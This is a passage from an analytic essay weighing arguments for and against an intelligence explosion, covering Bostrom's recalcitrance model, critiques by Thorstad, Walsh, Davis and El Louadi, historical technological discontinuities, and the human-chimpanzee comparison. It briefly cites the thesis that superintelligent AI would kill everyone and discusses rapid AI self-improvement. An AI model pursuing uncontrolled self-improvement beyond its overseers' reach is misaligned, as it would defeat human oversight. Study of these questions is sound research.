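In every row, the system does half the work at the start and more than half from then on, so all three rows describe a machine past the crossover. The rows show the three growth shapes described earlier. In Bostrom's version, growth is hyperbolic and ability becomes infinite in a finite time. With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential and ability only triples in that time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, growth eventually becomes linear. The shape depends only on the assumption about recalcitrance.

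Bostrom uses the model to illustrate his claim that feedback after the crossover tends strongly to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. The table supports this, since ability at month 18 is higher with feedback in every row. But a takeoff sped up by feedback can still take two thousand years. He also writes that feedback produces explosive growth "under a fairly wide range of different shapes of the recalcitrance curve". That is true if "explosive" means only that the curve heads towards infinity at some date. If recalcitrance falls by just 7% with each doubling of ability, instead of by half, ability still becomes infinite, but after about 20 years. A moderate takeoff, which Bostrom measures in months or years, requires a much steeper fall in recalcitrance or a starting pace much quicker than one doubling in 18 months.

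The equation also leaves out what Ord calls the generation time, because in it every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. If the system in Box 4 can use its gains only once every three months, when a new version is ready, its ability is about 6 at month 18 and passes 1,000 at month 30, even with recalcitrance falling as fast as Bostrom assumes. Ability no longer becomes infinite, but a thousandfold increase in two and a half years would still be a moderate takeoff. Delays of this length weaken Bostrom's conclusion far less than constant recalcitrance does.

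### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad sorts the chapter's reasons for low recalcitrance into three groups. The first consists of plausible developments: improvements to an emulated brain, better training data and more hardware. Each would help for a while, but Thorstad sees no reason to think that any would help enough, for long enough, to produce superintelligence. He remarks that humanity collectively already possesses the contents of the Library of Congress, and that this knowledge "has only taken us so far". This is a fair objection to the idea that reading could make a machine more intelligent than all of humanity combined. But Bostrom claims only that his fast reader would be weakly superintelligent, and no single person has read the whole library.

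Thorstad puts the missing insight and the two-part system in his second group. He regards both as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen, because Bostrom describes how they might occur without giving evidence that they will. He seems right about the insight. The two-part system is a little better, since it specifies a mechanism that researchers could look for, but Bostrom does not show that any real system works this way near human level.

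Thorstad's third charge, that Bostrom misreads history, is the most important because it concerns the assumption behind Box 4. Bostrom says that a doubling every 18 months under constant effort roughly matches Moore's law combined with software progress. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. By one economic estimate, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

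The rise in effort alone does not support that conclusion. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity by about three million. The capacity that engineers added each year grew by the same factor, while their effort grew eighteenfold, so each additional unit took roughly 165,000 times less effort. Each doubling took more effort than the last, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit, which fell by about 43% with each doubling instead of the 50% he assumed. With this correction, the model in Box 4 reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18. Bostrom had conceded in an endnote that the inputs to Moore's law had grown, and suggested that software progress might compensate.

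Thorstad's better objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. If each equal gain in ability takes more effort than the last, recalcitrance is rising, and Bostrom's equation gives growth slower than exponential.

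Whether this objection succeeds depends on the scale used to measure ability, since chess ratings are logarithmic. Ord points out that researchers could agree on which of two systems is more intelligent and still not know what numbers to give them. Recalcitrance in Box 4 falls if ability means computing capacity and rises if it means something like a chess rating. Bostrom seems to mean computing capacity, since he describes the model's outcome as speed superintelligence, a mind that does what a human mind does but much faster.

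On that reading, the model avoids Thorstad's objection but needs another assumption, that the system's contribution to its own improvement grows in proportion to its speed. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster will not design better chips a thousand times faster if it has to wait for factories and experiments. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates feedback through software, which has the shortest delays because it requires only training new models, from feedback through chip production, which has the longest because it requires building new plants. Much of Box 4's evidence for falling recalcitrance comes from chips, while the very short doubling times that Bostrom mentions elsewhere in the chapter depend on software. Evidence about chips cannot show that software research also takes less effort per unit of ability as it advances. A rapid takeoff driven by software requires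 that this effort fall, or at least not rise much.

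## The objection that nothing special happens at human level

Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff requires AI near human level to behave differently from earlier technologies, and many critics see no reason why it should. Some regard human level as an arbitrary point on the scale of intelligence. Others doubt that there is a single scale, or argue that proponents have too little evidence for such a strong claim.

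### One point on a spectrum

Walsh describes human intelligence as one point on a spectrum that runs from the cockroach through the mouse to the human. Because people differ in intelligence, it is really a range of points, and he complains that proponents of an intelligence explosion do not say which person a machine has to exceed. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the earth, and Darwin showed that people differ little from apes. Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is not special either, so he sees no reason to treat human level as a tipping point.

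The history is a good reason not to assume that a level of ability is important just because it is ours, but human level could still matter for some other reason. Walsh accepts that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point, so this part of his case is about where that point lies. If it lay somewhat above human level, Bostrom would be wrong about where it is, but the explosion could still happen.

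Walsh also chose a poor example of the view he is attacking. He quotes Bostrom's 2000 article on how quickly machines would surpass people, but cuts the sentences that give the reason, which is that Moore's law would keep doubling the machines' speed. That argument treats human level as an ordinary point on a steady curve. Bostrom's later book describes a crossover that is much closer to a tipping point.

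If human level is nothing special, there is no particular reason for machine progress to stop there either. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, argues similarly that engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many processors, which is easier than widening the human birth canal to fit a larger brain. The essay advises against thinking in terms of human-level AI at all. It predicts that weak systems will be better than people at some things and worse at others, and that strong ones will be far outside the human range. Walsh's premise therefore supports Bostrom's claim that machines would pass people, and counts only against the claim that something about human level would make their progress speed up.

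Two replies to Walsh try to show that human level is special. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017) appeals to the Church-Turing thesis. According to this thesis, a Turing machine (an abstract computer that follows simple rules and writes on an endless tape) can calculate exactly what a person could calculate with unlimited time and paper. Yampolskiy infers that human intelligence is special because it is equivalent to a universal computer, which can run any program. But apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers have been universal in this sense for decades and did not begin to redesign themselves, so universality can't be what a machine gains when it reaches human level.

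Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) give the other reply in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, borrowing it from the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark divides life into three stages. In the first, which includes bacteria, evolution produces both hardware and software. In the second, evolution produces the human body and brain, but people can redesign their own software, for example by going to school. Artificial general intelligence would belong to a third stage, in which both hardware and software can be designed, and Everitt and colleagues think this could allow unusually quick development. This is a good reason to expect machines to improve faster than brains, but the advantage does not begin at human level, because engineers have designed the hardware and software of every computer, including those far less intelligent than people.

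### The level at which AI can improve AI

A better reply is that human level matters because people still do much of the work of improving AI. Once a machine can do that work as well and at the same cost, its owner can get more research done by buying computers instead of waiting decades for new researchers to grow up and train. Human level is not special in itself, just as the price of electricity from coal has no special place in physics, yet buyers start to switch when solar power becomes cheaper than coal.

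This also answers Walsh's question about which person the machine must exceed. It must match AI researchers at AI research. It doesn't have to be as smart as the smartest person who ever lived, and it may still be worse than a child at many other things.

One reason the change might be fairly abrupt is that most of the speedup comes when machines take over the last few tasks. Suppose machines do their share of AI research almost instantly, while people take as long as before over the rest. If machines do half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to warn that one bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and both conclusions are correct. The example overstates the speedup, however, because experiments would still take time and computing power even if no people were involved.

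Walsh considers a related argument, that only people are intelligent enough to design new intelligence, and that what they design will not have to wait for evolution to improve it. He answers that this "supposes its conclusion", because it assumes that people can design an AI good enough to start a runaway process. People may not be able to build superhuman AI, and even if they do, it may not be good enough to start such a process.

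His first doubt conflicts with his own prediction of superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, because a machine that surpassed people in every area would also surpass them at AI research. His second doubt is more serious, because people already do AI research at human level and their work has not set off an intelligence explosion. A machine that matches human researchers would add to the research being done, but whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much each round of research improves the next machine, as it did for Good's machines and in Bostrom's model.

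So the charge of circular reasoning is too strong, but Walsh has found a missing premise. The main reply gives a reason to expect the source of research effort to change around human level, though it does not show that an intelligence explosion will follow.

Yampolskiy also questions whether human ability is enough. He compares people to programmers who have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but do not understand how it produces their intelligence. A machine might have to be well above human level before it could understand itself, and nobody knows how far above. He adds that a machine below human level might be able to start the process.

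The comparison with DNA may make self-improvement look harder than it is. Researchers already improve neural networks they poorly understand by changing the training method and testing the result. A machine could do the same without understanding itself deeply. It could also test changes on a copy of itself, whereas an experiment on human DNA would take a generation and be unethical. Human-level ability may therefore be enough to improve machines, even though it has not been enough to redesign people.

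Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that proponents confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech and images, he wrote in 2016, but people, not those computers, had improved deep learning itself. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would be better than people at every kind of work, including AI research. This follows from the definition of superintelligence, but it does not answer the objection for machines that are better than people at only some things.

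Later developments have weakened Walsh's examples. Ord lists cases in which AI has found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. He calls these minor examples of partial automation. They show that skill at a task and skill at improving AI can overlap, since a system good at programming can help write its successor, but they don't show how large the effect is.

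### The comparison with nuclear fission

Critics often cite the smoothness of AI progress as a reason not to expect anything dramatic. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond by comparing intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. The reaction dies out if the factor is below one and grows if it is above one. Adding uranium raises the factor smoothly from just below one to just above it, without changing the physics of each collision. The table starts with 1,000 neutrons and keeps the factor constant.

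| Multiplication factor | After 100 generations | After 500 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | about 145,000 | about 21 million |

A 2% difference in the factor separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows 21,000-fold. This threshold effect refutes any argument that smooth inputs must have smooth results. An observer who saw the factor rise steadily from 0.95 to 0.99 could not conclude that the next small rise would be equally harmless.

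The successive machines in Good's argument can behave in the same way. The corresponding factor is the size of each gain divided by the size of the one before. In the earlier cases, ability levelled off when the factor was 0.5 and kept accelerating when it was 1.2.

But uranium has a multiplication factor that physicists can measure as they approach the threshold. Nobody has shown that AI progress depends on a single number of this kind, or that the number would stay constant as the machines improved. If research became harder with each round, a factor of 1.2 could fall to 0.9. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described the closest equivalent, returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a system gets by using its gains to improve itself. He presented this as a set of open questions that had received little attention.

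The time each generation takes also matters. Uranium goes through a great many generations in a second, so even a factor slightly above one can soon cause an explosion. Ord's generation time for AI is currently a matter of months. With a factor of 1.01 and three months per generation, the gains would take more than 17 years to double in size. AI could cross such a threshold and look almost unchanged for years. An abrupt change requires a factor well above one, much shorter generations, or both.

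Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know where AI's thresholds are, but they cite the gap between people and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has at least one. They suggest that AI might lack only a last piece, perhaps better long-term memory, or might need a new design and another decade of research. They argue that the main thesis of If Anyone Builds It, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. A reader who rejects the fission comparison therefore still has to deal with the rest of their case.

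### Whether intelligence is one quantity

A threshold at human level makes little sense if no single scale of intelligence exists. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Davis (2014) objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as one number that can grow almost without limit. He expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but he thinks that without it there is much less reason to expect a quick step from human to superhuman intelligence.

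Processing speed, memory and brain size can be measured, but Davis points out that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Elephants have much larger brains than mice, and he asks why a supercomputer should compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, rather than as an elephant does to a mouse. He adds that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one does in ten times the time.

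MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom's argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. Bostrom wrote that even if we knew a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and that we could instead describe its abilities along many dimensions. MIRI prefers Chalmers's version of the argument, in which programming ability replaces intelligence and other reasoning abilities rise with it.

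That version is coherent, so Davis's objection doesn't show that the idea of an intelligence explosion is meaningless. But it does show that a single scale of intelligence leaves out the possibility that some abilities improve faster than others. Suppose AI research needs both programming and good judgement about which experiments to run, and its pace depends on the weaker of the two. Both start at 100. If programming rises to 400 while judgement rises to 110, research speeds up by only 10%. A proponent therefore has to argue that all the abilities AI research needs will improve at roughly the same time, or that the strong ones can make up for the weak ones.

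MIRI accepts much of this. Its reply lists the questions that matter for Bostrom's view, including whether improvements in a self-improving ability will keep leading to further improvements or repeatedly stall, whether they will improve other abilities too, and whether the process will take decades, months or hours. These are good questions, but listing them is not evidence about the answers. The reply therefore answers the charge that the hypothesis makes no sense, but barely changes how likely it is.

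MIRI has the stronger argument about speed. A group of AI scientists who thought a million times as fast as people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. It would be little comfort to the slower side that it could eventually reach the same results. MIRI grants that a discovery might need a particle accelerator, and that building it could then matter more than fast thinking. But speed alone does not make human level special, since computers have long been much faster than people at arithmetic. Speed becomes important for an explosion when the fast machine can also do the research.

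Davis also gives a reason to expect progress to slow near human level. He accepts that the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a human, but he doesn't accept Bostrom's conclusion that AI would cross it quickly. The thinking that made Einstein exceptional is so rare that we know less about it than about the thinking all people share, so a developer trying to reproduce it would have less to work from.

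A similar concern applies to systems that learn by imitating people, because human writing has many examples of ordinary reasoning, fewer of exceptional reasoning and none of superhuman reasoning. This would make human level special in the opposite way, because an easy method of improvement would stop working there. How much this matters depends on the subject. A program can learn which chess moves win by playing against itself, without a stronger player to copy, and computers can also check many mathematical proofs and programs. It is harder to check whether a research question is worth asking. Davis's point is therefore most convincing for abilities that people recognize in others but cannot easily test.

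### The burden of proof

Thorstad sets aside doubts about the concept of intelligence and begins his case with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, which is the probability one should give it before considering the particular evidence for it.

The strong claim he has in mind is that machine intelligence would keep growing exponentially or faster until machines exceeded people by as much as people exceed mice. He argues that proponents must give "many excellent reasons" to believe this, and that it is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that the evidence does not exclude it, or that a few considerations suggest it. Until they do, he thinks everyone should give the claim a low probability.

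The principle follows from the mathematics of probability. Raising a claim from a prior of 30% to a probability of 50% takes evidence about 2.3 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. With a prior of 1% the evidence must be 99 times as likely, and with a prior of 0.1%, 999 times. People who accept the principle can still disagree completely about whether the existing arguments are good enough, because they start from different priors.

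Thorstad has good grounds for a low prior on the claim he describes. Very few quantities grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, and Bostrom himself said that a fast transition had no precedent outside myth and religion. But weaker claims deserve higher priors. Chan and colleagues' version, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less, could be true even if growth levelled off long before machines were as far above people as people are above mice. It should therefore require less evidence than the most extreme version.

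Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, examines a similar reaction to forecasts that AI will transform the world this century. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which has funded a good deal of research on the subject. He suggests that people who find a forecast too wild usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder who predicts that a startup will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from all the startups that didn't become the next Google. Karnofsky thinks this is a sensible way to begin, but that there may be several simple ways of looking at the same forecast.

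Economic growth, one of his examples, shows how much a prior can depend on which stretch of history people choose. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, which makes a sudden explosion look unlikely. Over the whole of history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky warns against putting much weight on the projection, and two centuries of steady growth may mean that the old pattern has ended.

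He also describes an Open Philanthropy report that estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive from little more than how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had made and their lack of success so far. As of 2021, the report's best estimate was an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. These figures are low, but overcoming them would not require extraordinary evidence. However, they don't address Thorstad's objection, because he grants the arrival of human-level AI and doubts only the growth that is supposed to follow.

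The burden-of-proof argument can justify keeping a low probability, but it can't justify lowering it further by itself. Suppose a reader gives an intelligence explosion a 5% chance and then finds that Good's, Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments all fail. The reader should stay at about 5%, unless better arguments would probably have appeared by now if the hypothesis were true. Thorstad goes further and writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". That claim depends on his evidence against the predicted growth, chiefly that research gets harder as a field advances.

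### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025) gives the most empirical version of the objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writing that sixty years after Good's paper, the record contains "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. He also argues that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms such as surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies.

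He adds that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then stalled, and that people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. He also cites scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's errors to the computing power and data used in training. These formulas have held while computing power grew more than a millionfold, with no sudden change that might indicate a threshold.

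Several of El Louadi's supporting citations are weak. He quotes Good, citing page 33 of the 1965 paper, as predicting intelligence "far beyond the human level in all respects". Those words are not in Good's famous passage, which Thorstad cites to the same page. Good wrote there that human intelligence "would be left far behind". El Louadi also quotes a review by "McKenzie et al. (2025)", which he calls exhaustive, to support the conclusion that self-improvement appears irrelevant to current training methods. His reference list has no such work.

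A more serious problem is that the "observed" line in his main graph does not plot measured results. El Louadi explains that he used a scaling law to convert the growth in training compute into predicted error. The line falls from 2012 to 2025 without any bend because a smooth formula applied to smooth growth gives a smooth line. It would look the same if AI had begun to discover better algorithms during those years and models had improved much faster for a given amount of computing power. The graph therefore cannot show that no such acceleration occurred.

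He also compares yearly research spending, which he says rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach full marks, however fast their ability is growing. Better evidence about diminishing returns would need a measure without a maximum score.

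El Louadi starts from the fact that no intelligence explosion had happened by November 2025, which does not depend on any of the points above. He admits that this does not rule out future acceleration, but argues that sixty years without an explosion should make people more skeptical. The scaling laws add less to his case than he thinks, because the fission example shows that a quantity can rise smoothly right up to a threshold. How much the absence of an explosion should count against the hypothesis depends on how likely one was in those years if the hypothesis is true.

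### How much the missing explosion counts

For most of the sixty years, no machine could do AI research. Neither Good nor Bostrom expected an explosion under those conditions, since Good starts from an ultraintelligent machine and the feedback Bostrom describes becomes strong only around the crossover. The lack of an explosion during that time is therefore not evidence against either argument.

In an invented example, 1,000 possible worlds look the same to us at the start. AI that can do AI research leads to an intelligence explosion in 300 of them, so the hypothesis has a prior probability of 30%.

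Suppose first that we see no explosion before AI can do AI research. This is 98% likely even if the hypothesis is true, and the other 2% allows for an explosion that begins unexpectedly early. The observation therefore fits 294 of the 300 worlds where the hypothesis is true and all 700 where it is false. The probability of the hypothesis falls from 30% to 294/994, or 29.6%, so the absence of an explosion is very weak evidence against it.

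Now suppose that AI becomes able to do AI research and several years pass without an explosion. Assume this is only 10% likely if the hypothesis is true. Then 30 of the 300 worlds where the hypothesis is true still fit, along with the same 700 where it is false, so its probability falls to 30/730, or 4.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

| Prior probability | No explosion before AI can do AI research | No explosion for years afterwards |
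|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98% | 0.10% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 28.6% |

The first kind of observation barely changes anyone's confidence in the hypothesis. The second would lower everyone's confidence, and someone who started out as a confident believer would end up thinking the hypothesis more likely false than true.

The 10% figure assumes that the hypothesis predicts an explosion within a few years. If a proponent says it could take decades, several years without one might be 70% likely even if the hypothesis is true, and a prior of 30% would fall only to about 23%. A prediction with no time limit is harder to refute, but it also gives less reason to expect an explosion soon. Years without an explosion would count more against Bostrom's claim that a takeoff will probably be fast or moderate than against the claim that machines will eventually improve themselves.

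A hypothesis can therefore be unsupported either because nobody has yet been able to test it or because it has been tested and failed. For nearly all of El Louadi's sixty years, the intelligence explosion was unsupported only because nobody could test it. That is a reason not to be confident in the hypothesis, but it does little to justify confidence that it is false.

Real machines will not move from one column of the table to the other in a single day, because AI already does part of the work of AI research and its share can grow one task at a time. As that share grows, the 98% figure becomes too high, and each further year without a speed-up caused by AI is stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

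## Evidence from past technologies and from evolution

Machines do not yet do most of the work of AI research, so nobody can directly observe how progress changes when they do. Researchers have instead looked for comparable cases in the history of technology, in human evolution, and in games in which computers went from beginner to champion.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities. Its researchers collected suggestions, chose measures of progress for each, found historical data, and calculated how many years ahead of the old trend each new record was. In an example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year. Five years later, a development takes it to 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity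 is 95 years.

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities in 38 trends, each worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Most interrupted trends that were too short or noisy for the jump to mean much. Only 14 were both large, meaning worth at least 100 years, and robust, meaning that the earlier trend was so clear that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point. Whether a discontinuity is robust is a matter of judgement.

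Ten events caused those 14, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a rough upper limit for technology in general.

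The atomic bomb increased explosive power by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier pace would have. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would have the same effect as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from around 0.5 to 2, or one doubling every 500 years. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years from the unrounded data, and more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the old trend.

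AI Impacts found no sign, however, that nuclear weapons suddenly lowered the cost of explosive power. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the Manhattan Project's costs included. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, partly because the price of TNT leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

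### What the base rate means for AI

AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a jump around human-level AI and found none that raised the odds above "the extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it considers the question open. It had verified only about five discontinuities at the time. After the larger study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

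How low the base rate is depends on the question. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, or about 1% in a decade, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. The 1% figure is the right one for estimating whether AI will jump in the next ten years. An estimate of whether one particular step, from just below human level to well above it, will come as part of a jump should start from the 14% figure, which is not extremely low even as an upper limit.

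The study's two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image recognition systems, were smooth. Neither jumped ahead by as much as ten years of progress. Grace notes, however, that two trends are not many.

A more basic objection is that the choice of measure determines the result, as it does for the atomic bomb. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that people who find smooth patterns in the history of nuclear weapons have picked the measure and the period to suit their story. The same complaint applies to people who look for jumps.

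AI Impacts gives a reason to expect some measures to improve more smoothly than others. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 meters a second. Manufacturers will then spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Speed may jump when they succeed, but buyers pay so much more that value for money hardly changes. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, people may also search so hard for improvements in whatever they care about most that they find a steady supply of small ones. The results of the larger study roughly fit this, since trends in particular product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while other trends averaged 0.7.

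A forecast of a jump in AI has to specify which measure will jump. But the measure that changes most smoothly is not always the most important one. In 1945, one aircraft's ability to destroy a city with an atomic bomb mattered more to a government than the price of explosive power per ton of TNT equivalent.

The result also depends on how researchers extend the old trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola that pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. It lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Ship size did not keep following the hyperbola, which is a reason for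 caution about extending one in AI progress.

### Thresholds and faster growth

Some of the ten events looked sudden because steady progress did not count towards a record until the technology passed a threshold, and the same could happen with AI. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count towards the record until they could fly the 1,600 miles. The missile of 1957 was similar, because an unpowered projectile can cross an ocean only if it is extremely fast. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. Bostrom imagines an AI system with a specialized part and a general part, in which steady progress would look sudden in the same way.

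AI Impacts attributes the atomic bomb's jump in energy per kilogram mainly to the huge gap between nuclear and chemical energy, and not directly to the chain reaction. The bomb is therefore a less clear example of a threshold than it seems, and its inclusion among the ten events does little to support comparing AI to a reactor close to the critical point.

Changes in the speed of progress matter more here than jumps, because an intelligence explosion is not strictly a discontinuity. Grace found a fairly sharp change of speed in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. Grace calls this a quick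 observation that needs checking. If it is right, lasting acceleration is fairly common in the history of technology, and a jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress to come. However, an intelligence explosion would involve much more than a single change to a faster rate.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on technologies that improve themselves

None of the technologies in the study could help design its own successor, as an AI system that does AI research can. AI Impacts answers that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate events, so proponents must show why this one would be exceptional. That seems right as a starting point, but AI Impacts counted jumps in the 38 trends, so its data do not show how often feedback loops become that fast and lasting.

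The economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention would be a starting point for others, as gears were for steam engines and steam engines for railways. On this view, technology as a whole has always improved itself, but through so many inventors and industries that no single machine or company gets far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that an AI system able to rewrite itself could get far ahead.

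Their disagreement depends on how much of the work of improving AI one organization can do by itself. If better AI requires new chip factories, more electricity and knowledge from many other industries, its progress will depend on the wider economy, and Hanson's comparison is a good one. If a company's AI can find better training methods and the company can use them within weeks, the comparison is much weaker, because a steam engine could not improve steam engines in that way. The history of industry cannot show which description fits AI. Gradual change can still be very large, since the Industrial Revolution left the economy growing far faster than before.

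### From chimpanzees to humans

Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar anatomy. The two lineages separated several million years ago, a short time in evolution. Yet people have built nuclear power stations and flown to the moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing similar. Many people who expect a fast takeoff infer from this that a modest improvement near human level can have enormous effects, and that the same could happen in AI.

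In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued more carefully from this history that the returns to better brains did not diminish steeply, at least up to the human level. He reasoned that if each improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the last, evolution should have slowed drastically before it produced people. Instead, the step from an ape-like ancestor to modern humans took far less time than the evolution of the ape.

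The speed at which human intelligence evolved is some evidence against a barrier just below human level, but it has another possible explanation. As our ancestors came to depend more on tools, language and alliances, intelligence may have become more useful and selection for it stronger. In Bostrom's terms, optimization power would have risen while recalcitrance stayed the same or even increased. Human evolution also lacked the feedback in an intelligence explosion, because natural selection did not become more effective as brains improved, and people have never redesigned their own brains. At most, human evolution shows how much a better brain can achieve, not how quickly one intelligent system could build another.

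The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply in 2018. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for doing science or building machines, and that the gap between them and people is much smaller at the things they were selected for. A quality that a designer ignores can change very suddenly as a side effect of something else. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they should find the intermediate steps that evolution passed over, and usefulness should rise more smoothly. AI Impacts similarly concludes that an engineer who aimed for human-like success could probably have made a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a person but somewhat less capable.

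Christiano's smooth path is still fast. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even the four-year doubling would be far faster than the recent growth of a few percent a year. He argues against a sudden jump but does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

One response is that evolution always selects for fitness, and humans now dominate the planet, so fitness itself must have jumped. A defender of Christiano, commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, answers that evolution favors what helps an animal now, while the greatest benefits of culture arrive many generations later. Developers, by contrast, will choose AI systems for being useful, and culture is useful. The post questions whether people will make every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. If they overlook one for years, finding it could still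 cause a jump.

The defender dismisses that question too easily, because wanting a useful system does not guarantee that small steps lead to it. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that evolution reached human abilities by adding fairly few genes to an animal much like a chimpanzee, so a small change to a design can bring a very broad gain in ability. Christiano has shown only that AI need not repeat this pattern.

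### The part played by culture

Much of the gap in achievement opened long after the human brain reached its present size. People with brains like ours lived by hunting and gathering for most of our species' history, and no individual could build a power station without knowledge from earlier generations. AI Impacts therefore questions whether people owe their success to far superior individual intelligence or to innovations such as language, which let groups share what they learn.

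Slightly better sharing can greatly increase what a group knows. Suppose each generation discovers ten useful skills and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, the group's knowledge levels off at 20 skills. At 90% it levels off at 100, and at 99% at 1,000. The improvement from 90% to 99% multiplies the group's knowledge by ten, though nobody discovers anything faster. A small difference between human and chimpanzee brains could have had a similar effect if it made people slightly better at learning from one another.

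AI systems already have most of this advantage. Developers train them on a large part of what humanity has written, and can copy everything that one trained system has learned. Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with evolution altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Those who use the comparison say that evolution slowly produced human learning, which then advanced much faster than evolution. They expect AI training to produce a process inside the machine that advances faster than training in the same way. But almost nothing that an animal learned could be passed on through its genes, so before culture nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. AI training changes the network itself, so later copies keep what it learned.

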